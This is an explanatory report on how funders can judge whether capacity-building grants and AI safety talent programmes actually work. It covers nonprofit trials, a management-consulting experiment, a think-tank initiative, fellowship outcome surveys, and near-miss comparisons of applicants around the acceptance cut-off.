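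It would also help to know whether rising scores accompany changes outside the questionnaire. TCC Group's *Deaconess Impact Partnership Retrospective Evaluation Final Report* (2017) is a small test of the CCAT, which TCC Group created. The Deaconess Foundation gave 22 nonprofits four years of intensive support each, in three cohorts between 2005 and 2016. Average overall scores fell by 11 points in the first cohort and rose by 18 and 3 points in the other two. TCC Group uses 15 points as its threshold for a real change. None of the narrower scores improved by a statistically significant amount. Technology scores rose by an average of 38 points among nonprofits that worked on technology, but scores for leaders' vision fell by an average of 9 points among those that worked on it.

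The scores were not clearly related to budget growth, and they did not predict which four organizations would later close or merge. This is only weak evidence against the support, because the sample was tiny, some records were missing and the 2008 recession hit midway through. It is also only weak evidence against the CCAT, since merging can make sense for a healthy organization. Still, the results do not support using such scores as an early warning of trouble.

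### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Funders commonly score an organization before and after the support and count the difference as progress. This can be misleading, as the control group in the Compassion Capital Fund trial shows. The share of nonprofits with a written strategic plan rose by 21 percentage points among those supported and by 7 points in the control group. The evaluators' adjusted estimate of the programme's effect was 11 points, about half of the supported group's raw gain. Formal orientation for new board members became 17 points more common in the supported group and 12 points more common in the control group, and the evaluators found no significant effect.

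A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit, and it would have missed one of this programme's better results. The average number of funding sources fell from 2.6 to 2.5 in the supported group and from 2.8 to 1.8 in the control group. The follow-up came during a recession, and the support seems to have protected nonprofits from most of the loss.

There are other reasons to distrust the comparison. Organizations often ask for help when something has gone wrong, and such problems tend to pass anyway. A manager who has just learned what good financial control looks like may give the organization a lower mark than before, even though nothing has got worse. This might explain some of the falling scores in the Deaconess programme. The person who answered the first time may have left. A grantee that hopes for another grant also has a reason to report improvement.

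Asking grantees whether they liked the support doesn't test whether it made them stronger. In SSIR, a magazine on philanthropy and nonprofits, Lucy Brainard writes that the Overdeck Family Foundation has put nearly $6 million into more than 200 capacity-building projects since 2020. It asks grantees about satisfaction when a project ends, about changes in practice six to 12 months later, and about performance after at least a year. By the second check, some projects that grantees had rated highly had produced no lasting change, so the foundation dropped certain providers. It also recorded average increases of 114 percent in earned revenue and 125 percent in the number of people reached, but Brainard accepts that these can't be attributed to the support alone. Without a comparison group, a funder can learn less from those averages than from the finding that some popular projects had no visible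 effect.

### What carries over to AI safety organizations

Most nonprofits in the Compassion Capital Fund trial were very different from an AI safety lab. The nonprofits in the trial were 16 years old on average. Forty percent had an unpaid director, 77 percent of staff positions were unpaid, and about half the nonprofits kept their client records on paper. Many of the improvements were in basics such as accounting software, which an organization with several million dollars and a technical staff probably already has.

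The size of the support also matters. Forty-three hours of advice and a grant of about $10,000 are somewhat like the consulting that RAISEimpact offers to AI safety organizations, but nothing like the $70 million that Coefficient recommended for Redwood Research. The trial is therefore some evidence that outside advisers can get a small organization to adopt practices it lacks within 15 months, but almost no evidence about whether an organization can triple in size and still do good work.

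The Deaconess programme is a little more relevant to growth, because its grantees could spend the money on salaries. Foundation staff had more doubts about funding salaries than about anything else they paid for. Some grantees hired people without being clear what the new job was for, then replaced them. One interviewee was unsure whether any of the second cohort's new positions still existed. AI safety funders may be able to pay salaries for longer than Deaconess could, but an organization hiring in a hurry seems just as likely to be confused about what a new manager is supposed to do.

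Fast growth makes before-and-after comparisons even less trustworthy. When an organization goes from three staff to 12 within a year, as Kairos has, it will probably acquire job descriptions, a budget process and someone to run operations whether or not a consultant recommends them. A consultant working there at the time would look effective even if they had not caused those changes. Growth can also hide the benefit of good advice. Systems that were fine for three people may be poor for 12, so a well-advised organization could score lower at the end than at the start.

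A control group would solve much of this, but randomized trials of this kind of support are still hard to find. Rao and Thiemel (2024), in *Peer Learning and Productivity Across NGOs*, registered one with 42 organizations that share a funder. Half were invited to monthly online meetings to discuss common problems such as managing volunteers and forming partnerships. The trial is so small that it can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much organizations differ from one another. *Enhancing the Organizational Evaluation Capacity of NGOs* (2025), a nonrandomized study of evaluation training, still describes the evidence in its area as limited.

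The small number of AI safety organizations would be a serious obstacle to a trial. In the Compassion Capital Fund trial, support raised the share of nonprofits with a strategic plan by about a fifth of a standard deviation. By the usual standards, detecting an effect of that size on a single measure takes almost 800 organizations. The coordination groups that Future Matters runs cover roughly 130. A trial that included all of them could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, though adjusting for where each organization started would let it detect smaller ones. A lottery for places on a consulting programme could therefore show whether the programme has a very large effect, but failing to detect an effect would not rule out a modest one.

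With so few organizations, it makes sense to choose measures that are hard to exaggerate and relate directly to the problem the grant is meant to solve. For the testing nonprofit with the $2 million grant, payroll records and calendars could show whether the new managers stay and whether the researchers get more time for testing. A score for "management capacity" would combine these facts with many unrelated to the grant, so if it rose, the funder wouldn't know whether the researchers had got their day a week back.

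## Testing whether stronger organizations achieve more

Even if the new managers stay and the researchers get back a day a week, the funder has to find out whether the nonprofit catches more instances of dangerous behaviour in AI models as a result. Few studies of any kind of organization measure whether support improves what the organization achieves, and the best of them took place in textile factories.

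### Better management in Indian factories

In 2008 a team of economists considered 66 textile firms around Mumbai, recruited 17, and randomly chose 11 of those to receive free help from an international consulting company. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the firms had about 270 employees on average, and their factory floors were often dirty and disorganized. Faults in the cloth were so common that 19 percent of the workforce worked on checking and mending it.

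The consultants first spent about 15 days at each plant in both groups. They assessed how managers ran the plant, set up regular measurement of its output and quality, and wrote recommendations. The 11 chosen firms then got four months of help carrying out the recommendations, at about 15 days a month per plant. The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices, such as recording faults by type and reviewing the records daily. In all, each plant that got this further help received about 75 days of consulting. Assuming eight-hour days, that is roughly 14 times the one-to-one help the average nonprofit received in the Compassion Capital Fund trial.

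Output rose by 9.4 percent in the plants that got the extra help. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported that productivity, meaning how much a plant makes from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials, rose by 17 percent in the first year. J-PAL's summary of the experiment says that quality defects fell by about half, while the Innovation Growth Lab's says about a third. The researchers estimated from these changes that profits rose by around $325,000 a year per plant. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at commercial rates, so if the profit estimate is right, a plant would have earned back the fee in about nine months.

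Because the comparison firms also got a diagnosis and recommendations, the experiment measured what four months of practical help added to written advice. Every firm in the experiment got the advice, so it can't show how much the advice achieved alone. The result is encouraging for funders who are considering paying someone to stay and help an organization carry out a review's recommendations, rather than paying for the review alone.

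*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants that got the extra help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Two of the most common explanations for the losses were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Practices had often spread to other plants in the same firm but rarely to other firms. AI safety organizations compete hard for managers, so a funder should expect an organization to lose some of the benefit of good management when a manager leaves.

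### Why factories are an easy case

Seventeen firms were enough because the effects were large and the researchers measured every plant repeatedly, so they could see changes that one survey before and one after would probably have missed. A trial of strategic planning among nonprofits would need hundreds of organizations.

A factory's output is also unusually easy to judge. A metre of cloth this year is much the same as one last year, fewer faults are clearly better, and customers pay for the result. The nonprofit that tests AI models, however, could double its number of tests by running easier ones. Nobody pays it according to how much danger each test averts, and a test that found nothing last year may be useless on this year's models.

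The factories also had a lot of room to improve. All 38 practices were standard in American, European and Japanese manufacturing, and many of the firms had not heard of the less common ones. Some AI safety organizations may be just as badly run, but weak management is not always what limits their work. The owners had also agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to change than owners who had not.

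The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better management can improve results, but much weaker evidence about how often it will in an AI safety organization.

### Ten years of core funding for think tanks

The Think Tank Initiative, which ran from 2008 to 2019, is a closer equivalent for policy groups. Canada's International Development Research Centre managed it for a group of donors that included the Hewlett and Gates foundations. It supported 43 think tanks in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, with a budget of well over 200 million Canadian dollars. Most of the support was core funding, intended to cover 20 to 30 percent of each think tank's operating expenses, according to On Think Tanks' *The external evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative* (2013). The think tanks also received training, and advice from programme officers based in their regions.

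*External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) covers the initiative's second five years. The evaluators followed 13 of the 43 think tanks through three rounds of interviews and interviewed the directors of all 43 once. In the last round, they spoke to 71 staff members of the 13 think tanks but only 37 outside observers. They had no comparison group, and the programme's monitoring data was too poor to provide a numerical baseline. They acknowledge that their findings on research quality and policy influence rely heavily on the think tanks' own assessments of themselves.

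The evaluators judged that, of the 40 think tanks they could classify, half had transformed themselves or grown quickly, a third had consolidated their position, and the rest had mainly survived. The evidence that the programme caused these changes is weaker than some of the figures suggest. For example, the evaluators report that improvements in communications were due "entirely or very much" to the programme at 39 of the 43 think tanks. Those ratings came from the programme's own regional officers and from staff at 11 of the think tanks it funded. Both groups knew the work well, but they had reasons to think the money had mattered.

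For policy influence, the evaluators examined particular pieces of research and communication that the programme had supported. They sorted the results as follows.

| Result of the supported work | Entries |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 2 |
| Taking part in policy debates, without a specific result | 6 |
| Greater general awareness of the evidence | 2 |
| Material for civil society campaigns | 2 |
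| Concern that evidence was unlikely to have much influence | 2 |
| No actual influence so far | 5 |

The evaluators chose the 19 cases to learn about the programme's influence, not at random, so the two direct successes do not give a success rate. The think tanks were also reluctant to claim credit. Several saw their job as informing public debate, and some worried that they would lose their reputation for independence if they campaigned for a particular outcome.

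In February 2016 the government of El Salvador proposed a pension reform without consulting the main groups affected, and wanted parliament to pass it within 60 days. FUSADES, a Salvadoran think tank that had built up its communications with the programme's support, posted video clips and short messages almost daily and was very active in a coalition against the bill. In September 2017 parliament unanimously passed a version that met the coalition's main demands. The programme's support may well have helped, but the government might have backed down anyway, because protests had broken out within days of the proposal and workers, pensioners and businesses all opposed it.

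The evaluators mostly looked at what they call positioning, which includes a think tank's credibility, relationships and part in policy debates, because policy change was almost entirely outside the programme's control. They concluded that most of the think tanks were stronger and that most had used this strength to play a more central role in debates, but that it would be inappropriate to credit the programme directly with policy changes. They also thought that a failure to influence policy should not count against the programme's approach, since so much depends on local politics.

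Both points have some merit, but together they mean that no result could support or undermine the theory. Better positioning is valuable only if it sometimes leads to better policy, and the evaluation cannot show how often it does.

### Could the donors have tested it?

Peter Taylor, who managed the programme in its second half, explains in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (2022) why there was no comparison group. The donors discussed at length whether to ask how the think tanks would have done without support. They had chosen the think tanks through an open competition, so they had a list of rejected applicants, but they thought studying those applicants was unrealistic. Some also raised the possibility of a randomized trial. The donors decided not to make effects on people's lives a central question because they doubted that evaluators could answer it.

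Taylor thinks experiments may be unsuitable for organizations as varied as think tanks. It is reasonable to object to scoring a start-up in Rwanda and a long-established institute in India on one scale. Rejected think tanks also had little reason to sit through years of interviews. But the programme was already surveying policymakers about where they got their evidence and what they thought of it, and it could have asked them about some of the rejected applicants too. That comparison would have been better than none, though rough, since the evaluators had doubts about how relevant the surveys were.

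The donors also didn't agree at the start on what success would be. Some wanted evidence that would improve decisions, some wanted a "step change" in how think tanks performed, and others wanted each think tank to improve on its own starting point. The programme had no detailed theory of change until the evaluators of its first phase drew one up, about five years after it began.

### What the think tanks can still teach funders

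The evaluation is more useful on how to give support. The evaluators found that core funding did the most good, followed by regular advice from a programme officer who knew the organization. They struggled to find clear results from training, which was often piecemeal and poorly suited to such a varied group. Organizations generally prefer money they can spend freely to courses chosen by someone else, so interviews with them will tend to favour core funding. But that preference doesn't explain why the think tanks also valued the advice.

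FUSADES, a strong think tank, had a privileged relationship with right-wing governments for years but lost its access when the left won power in 2009. The evaluators found that a think tank's reputation and allies could matter more than the quality of its research. An AI policy group could likewise double its staff and publish better proposals and still lose most of its influence after an election.

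A stronger organization may also use its new capacity for something other than its main work. CRES, a think tank in Senegal, won a large British-funded project on flooding in Dakar. Without the programme's support, it would have failed the financial and management checks. The project brought money, new skills and visible improvements in flood control, but it also strained the organization, and the evaluators saw a risk that operational work would leave too little capacity for good research. An AI safety nonprofit that becomes good at managing big contracts could be drawn away from its main work in the same way if an AI company offers it one.

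Some of the gains looked fragile. As core funding ended, several think tanks went back to relying on consultancy, and at least two no longer had any national staff with doctorates. The evaluators think transforming an organization takes about ten years, and that nobody could have predicted at the start which of the weaker think tanks would succeed. Funders who expect powerful AI in much less than ten years can't wait for the same kind of evidence.

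### When growth is worth counting

Growth makes an organization more valuable if its work is already known to do good. On this reasoning, the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation moved from 1999 towards large, flexible grants for a small number of American youth charities, aiming to expand programmes that worked. Between 2001 and 2012, the grants averaged $3.9 million over three years, and grantees could spend them freely as long as they kept to an agreed business plan.

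Ryan and Taylor (2013) report in *The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation's Youth Development Fund* that, while the foundation supported them, grantees increased the number of young people they served by an average of 19 percent a year and their spending by 17 percent. In 2000, none of the young people were in a programme that had passed a rigorous independent evaluation, ideally a randomized trial. By 2012, 54 percent were, and another 36 percent were in programmes whose participants had done better than similar young people outside them.

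These impressive figures do not show how much the foundation caused. It looked for charities with strong leaders and big ambitions to grow, and there was no comparison group of similar charities. The portfolio also grew from three grantees to 23, so some of the rise in proven programmes may have come from adding charities with good evidence rather than improving existing grantees. To judge the foundation's contribution, Ryan and Taylor rely on more than 150 confidential interviews with grantees' leaders, who called its help decisive. They did not interview applicants the foundation had investigated and turned down.

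Even so, the foundation had a much better reason than AI safety funders to count growth as success. If a trial has shown that a programme helps teenagers, serving twice as many will probably do about twice as much good, provided quality holds up. AI safety funders have no such trial, so if Redwood Research doubles in size with Coefficient's money, they still have to judge whether the extra research is any good.

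The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme and MacKenzie Scott's gifts are often cited as further evidence for flexible funding. Ford launched BUILD in 2016 with a plan to give social justice organizations $1 billion, mostly in five-year grants that combined flexible money with help to strengthen the organizations. Scott has given thousands of nonprofits large unrestricted gifts, typically worth millions of dollars each. BUILD's evaluators relied mainly on surveys, interviews and grantees' reports, and the Center for Effective Philanthropy has surveyed and interviewed Scott's recipients over several years. In both cases most recipients say that the money made them stronger and helped them do more for the people they serve. These responses are good evidence that recipients could handle the money, which some critics of Scott's giving had doubted. But they are weak evidence of how much more recipients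 achieved than they would have with ordinary grants, because few organizations given several million dollars would say that it made no difference.

In New York's Change Capital Fund, a group of donors gave four community organizations money to improve their data systems and coordinate their services, and also wanted results on jobs and education. De La Rosa Aceves and Greenberg (2018), in *Investing Together*, found that staff did not always understand how the internal improvements were supposed to produce those results. Some organizations had applied because they lacked good data, then found that the donors expected them to report it. De La Rosa Aceves and Greenberg suggest measuring in stages, starting with whether staff use a new system, then whether they use it to improve services, and finally whether clients do better.

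### Freedom for scientists

Research organizations need different evidence because their successes are rare and hard to predict. The most relevant study is about individual scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists for years, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving of early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure.

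The economists followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Their main comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1 percent.

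Howard Hughes might simply have picked people who were about to do their best work. The economists reply that its scientists also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Rising stars should have had fewer such flops, while people taking bigger risks should have had more flops and more successes. Howard Hughes may still have been good at spotting scientists who were about to become bolder. Its support was also generous, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of freedom and money.

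This is the best reason AI safety funders have to think that long, flexible support can improve research. It also suggests that funders who give such support should expect more failures and shouldn't cut a group off after a disappointing first year. But citations are a worse measure of success in AI safety than in biomedicine, because a paper can be widely cited for helping companies build more powerful models, which might increase the risk the funder wants to reduce.

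### How strong the link looks for AI safety

The best-supported claim is that practical help with management can make an organization produce more of what it already produces. The Howard Hughes study moderately supports the idea that freedom and money lead to more important research. For policy influence, there is almost no evidence beyond the accounts of funders and grantees. Strong policy groups probably have more influence than weak ones, but funders have no good estimate of how much more.

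A funder of the testing nonprofit could do better than most of these studies by using a measure similar to the factories' count of faults. An independent team could train several models with hidden dangerous behaviours and mix them with models that have none. The nonprofit would test them all without knowing which were dangerous, once before the new managers arrive and again a year later. Each round would need new models of similar difficulty. The funder should also run the exercise with another testing group, since methods improve everywhere over time. If the nonprofit found 4 of 10 hidden dangers in the first round and 7 in the second, while the other group stayed at 4, the new managers might have contributed to the improvement. With only ten hidden dangers, though, a change that size could easily be luck, so the funder would need a larger set of models or several rounds.

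## Estimating what talent programmes add

Fellowship funders want to know how many people are doing useful safety work because of the programme, but programmes usually publish the share of their alumni who now work in the field. In 2026 an independent evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot Impact's courses, had published about their results. None had published data on any comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.

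Some of the most impressive figures had the least supporting evidence. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertised that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs's claim that 90 percent of its alumni are in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. Better evidence may exist privately, since MATS's director says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail but has not published the results.

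### What the published figures can support

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the largest survey. In 2023, Coefficient asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organization that Coefficient's capacity-building team funded. University groups came up most often (25 percent), followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent). Only 2 percent named MATS, but it was new, and the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

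Coefficient found some of these people through the programmes it wanted to assess, and they knew Coefficient was asking. It also left out people who had joined a university group and then gone into another field, such as banking, so the results can't show how often a group changes a career. An influence could also make someone's top four without being necessary to their career choice. Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. A student whom Yudkowsky had already persuaded might join a university group and value it highly, even though they would have found another way into the field without it.

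Talent programmes can at least get a success rate by surveying their alumni. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72, or 46 percent, replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. More than a third of that group were working independently rather than as employees or interns. The share of all alumni surveyed who were working on alignment would be about 36 percent if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, and about 90 percent if all of them were.

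MATS also asked whether publications would have happened without the programme. 78 percent thought theirs might not have, but that figure combines "possibly" with "probably", which are very different answers. In the same survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, at a time when MATS was paying $4,800 a month. This result has attracted more attention. The auditor took it as a sign that MATS picks people determined enough to enter the field anyway. It could also mean that they had no other option nearly as good, in which case MATS may have made a large difference to them.

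A later survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS treats it as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. Even as an upper bound it needs care, because the results by cohort imply that about 95 percent of respondents worked at AI safety organizations and about 81 percent at leading AI companies, so roughly three-quarters must have been counted in both groups. The written takeaways give the share at AI safety organizations as "50–80%+".

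People can also be sincerely wrong about how much a course taught them. The UK government's *Evaluation Academy* (2025), which trained civil servants in evaluation, had a control group. Participants rated their confidence about one point higher on a five-point scale than the control group, and their networks across government grew by about eight people more. But they did not do significantly better on questions testing their knowledge of evaluation. An evaluator who asked only about confidence would have concluded that they learned a lot.

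Public records avoid some of these problems. Kairos used them to count about 80 former participants in full-time safety roles. An AI agent searched for everyone in Kairos's records, and staff then checked each match and whether the employer met a fairly high standard. Kairos calls the count conservative, which seems right, since such a search will miss people with little public presence. But Kairos did not publish how many people it searched for, and 80 would be a very good result out of 400 but a poor one out of 4,000.

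BlueDot did report how many people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course, and it had their original applications. Of the 342 people admitted, only 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them enter it sooner or become better at the work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 per newcomer if the course deserves credit for all 105, or £7,500 if it deserves credit only for the 20.

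BlueDot had received 450 applications and made no offer to 108 of the applicants. Looking them up in the same way would have taken little effort and been very informative. ChatGPT came out during those two years and interest in AI rose sharply, so some of the 108 probably went into AI safety too.

The most careful estimate is for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams to work on a safety project with a mentor. The camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 a year to run, and was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. MATS's director suggests that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. Two directors of the firm the camp hired had taken part in it, though a colleague did the analysis.

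The assessor looked at 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one of them first published work related to AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The survey was much less useful because only 24 of 249 former participants replied. Four called the camp pivotal, which is 17 percent of those who replied but only 1.6 percent of the 249.

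The assessor estimated from this that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The full range runs from $6,000, using the camp's lowest budget and the higher rate, to $60,000, using its highest budget and the lower rate. All but the highest figure are below the $53,000 that the assessor calculated for a year of retraining on a Long-Term Future Fund grant. But nobody knows what those eight people would have done without the camp. The assessor accepts that a person who gives up weeks of free time to an AI safety project may be about to enter the field anyway.

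Two or more programmes can also count the same career. An analyst reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that 139 people, more than a fifth, had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen had moved directly between MATS and SPAR. The analyst also estimated that around 30 fellows worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, which some funders would count as a harm. The analyst labelled the jobs quickly and partly subjectively, and could not think of a way to find out how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship.

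ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, has already responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its measures before sending out the survey. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

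### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

A near-miss comparison estimates what a programme adds using only the applicants just above and just below the acceptance cut-off, who should be nearly alike. Comparing all the fellows with everyone the programme rejected would be unfair, because the fellows were stronger applicants to begin with.

Suppose a programme scores applications out of 100 and accepts everyone who gets 70 or more. An evaluator could compare applicants who scored 70 to 74 with those who scored 65 to 69. If 55 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second have safety jobs 18 months later, the difference is 15 percentage points.

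Part of that difference may be because the accepted group scored about five points higher. Regression discontinuity can remove that part. The evaluator plots the share of people at each score who got safety jobs, fits one line to the results below 70 and another to the results above it, and measures the gap between the lines at exactly 70. If better scores go with better careers and the programme does nothing, the lines will meet at 70. If instead the lower line reaches 44 percent at the cut-off and the upper line starts at 52 percent, the programme's estimated effect is 8 percentage points, and the other 7 come from having stronger applicants.

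This works only if staff do not raise favourites' scores to get them in, and if nothing else changes at the same score. Warning signs would include an unusual number of people at exactly 70, or a sudden jump at 70 in something the programme can't have affected, such as earlier research experience. The cut-off does not have to be arbitrary. ML4Good sometimes takes everyone who meets a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places, and the method still works as long as some applicants fall just short.

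In practice, some accepted people drop out and some rejected people get in later. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing the gap in jobs by the gap in attendance. If 90 percent of people just above the line attend and 10 percent of people just below it eventually do, an 8-point gap in jobs implies an effect of 10 points on those whose attendance depended on the admission decision.

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied the method to Dutch grants for recent PhDs. Over the next eight years, winners just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money as applicants just below it, a difference of about €180,000. What the winners achieved with the first grant did not seem to explain the gap. Winning once apparently helped them win again, and part of the gap arose because rejected applicants applied for other grants less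 often.

A fellowship could produce the same pattern. If rejection discourages people from trying again, comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out will overstate the programme's benefit, because the difference between the two groups will include the harm done to those rejected as well as the good done for the fellows.

Jacob and Lefgren published two studies of American biomedical funding in 2011. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, they estimated that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of about 20 percent. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, they found that much larger grants, worth roughly $1.7 million each, also led to about one extra publication, an increase of only 7 percent. They suggested that researchers who missed out had found money elsewhere. In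 AI safety, someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may well do another fellowship instead. Comparing such people with those who narrowly got in would then show what MATS adds to the alternatives, but not what fellowships achieve as a whole.

### How many applicants it takes

Most of these programmes are too small to run the comparison alone. Take the simple version first, with 55 percent of accepted applicants in safety jobs and 40 percent of near-misses. By the usual standards, the number needed in each group is

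7.85 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170.

The 7.85 comes from those standards. The part in brackets measures how much outcomes vary from person to person, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, detecting a difference half as big takes about four times as many people.

Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it depends on where each fitted line ends at the cut-off, and the end of a line is harder to estimate than the average of the points along it. If scores are spread evenly and the lines are straight, it needs four times as many people, or about 680 on each side of the cut-off.

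ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16. A programme that could contribute 15 people on each side of the cutoff per round would need 12 rounds for the simple comparison and 46 for the stronger one. Pooling data across programmes would be quicker.

A few programmes might manage the simple comparison without help. ML4Good runs around 12 bootcamps a year and typically interviews about 40 people for each and takes 20, so it must reject about 240 interviewees a year. But not all of those are near-misses, and a short bootcamp probably raises the chance of a safety job by less than 15 percentage points. MATS says about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 round, some 600 reached the final stage and around 120 received offers. Each mentor or group of mentors ranked its own applicants, so an evaluator could compare the last person each accepted with the first person each passed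 over. That might yield several dozen well-matched pairs per round.

Pooling would require everyone to agree on what counts as a safety job and when to check for one. The evaluator should compare applicants only with others from the same round, because a score of 70 at one programme may be equivalent to a 50 at another. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which applicants were accepted. The programmes should also publish their plan before anyone looks at the data, so that none of them can analyse the data privately and release the results only if they are flattering.

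Some of the tools for making these estimates may be on the way. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of consenting programme participants and job applicants, and hopes that it will also track the impact of talent programmes. This could produce biased results if people who have left the field are more likely to opt out. Coefficient Giving recently received almost 500 applications to a call for proposals on careers programmes. It found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and is considering an internal project to set clearer standards. As the largest funder of such programmes, it could presumably require applicants to meet those standards.

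### Who else would have got the job?

Even a large near-miss comparison can greatly overstate a programme's effect if fellows and near-misses compete for the same jobs. Suppose 200 fellows and 200 near-misses compete for 190 vacancies that employers will fill with or without the programme. With the programme, employers hire 110 fellows (55 percent) and 80 near-misses (40 percent). Without it, they would have hired about 95 people from each group. The comparison shows a gain of 15 percentage points, but the field employs the same number of people either way. The programme changes only who gets hired, although employers may gain a little if the fellows are better trained.

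That is displacement, and how common it is depends on what the field is short of. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Kairos argued in April that the biggest shortage was no longer of researchers but of generalists, who can run projects and organizations. If that is right, a programme that trains one more junior researcher may mostly change who gets hired, while one that trains a good operations manager may fill a post that would have stayed empty. Founders can create jobs instead of filling existing ones, as Marius Hobbhahn did by starting Apollo.

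Fellows can't tell an evaluator much about this, because they rarely know who else applied. Employers do know, and the best time to ask them is when they make the hire.

| Question for the employer | Suggests the field gained someone | Suggests displacement |
|---|---|---|
| What would you have done if this person had not applied? | Left the post empty or dropped the project | Hired the runner-up |
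| How much worse was the runner-up? | Could not have done the main part of the job | Hardly any worse |
| How long had you been looking? | Months, with the post advertised more than once | A few weeks, with several good candidates |
| Would you have found this person without the programme? | No, they were new to the field | Yes, we already knew them |

Employers tend to think well of the person they have just chosen, so it would help if they rated the runner-up before making the offer. An evaluator could then check what the runner-up was doing a year later. If the runner-up had found another safety job, the field probably lost less than the employer's answer suggests, although the runner-up may have taken that job from someone else.

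Hardly anyone has tried to estimate what talent programmes add. 80,000 Hours came closest when it reported 15 headhunting cases in which an organization hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. This suggests the employers would have missed those people, but it doesn't show how good the next candidates were.

Displacement can greatly change a programme's apparent value. Suppose a fellowship costs $10,000 per person and takes 100 people, 55 of whom end up in safety jobs, at about $18,000 per placement. If 40 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the cost per additional person is about $67,000. If employers would have filled 9 of the remaining 15 posts with someone just as good, the cost rises to about $167,000. The fellowship could still be good value at that price, but a funder who had seen only the placement rate would underestimate the cost by a factor of nine.

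### Is conversion the right thing to measure?

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good said that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three people in a group of about 15, and that those three often go on to have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss comparison would leave them out. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

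Both arguments are reasonable, and which is right depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose each of the top three does ten times as much good as each of the other 12. If the bootcamp is responsible for 10 percent of what the top three achieve and 40 percent of what the others do, most of its effect comes from the others (4.8 units against 3). If the first figure is 20 percent instead, most of the effect comes from the top three (6 against 4.8). A near-miss comparison can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but it can't settle whether the programme should exist. To learn about the strongest applicants, an evaluator could follow those who won a place but couldn't take it up because of a visa problem or a clash of dates.

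MATS's director says the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have come eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. If safety work will matter most over the next five years, starting six months earlier adds about a tenth to what a person can contribute. Evaluators can measure the speed-up with the same two groups of applicants by recording when each person starts their first safety job. If a programme only speeds people up, the gap between the groups should be wide after six months and then close as the near-misses catch up, so a single check at 18 months might miss the effect completely.

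Programmes also do some of employers' screening. A small organization without a recruiter can look at who got into a competitive fellowship and interview those people first. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills and 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, so fellows seem to think both matter. Screening is useful, but a funder should want to know whether it is the main benefit, because a shared test for job applicants would cost far less than months of stipends and mentoring.

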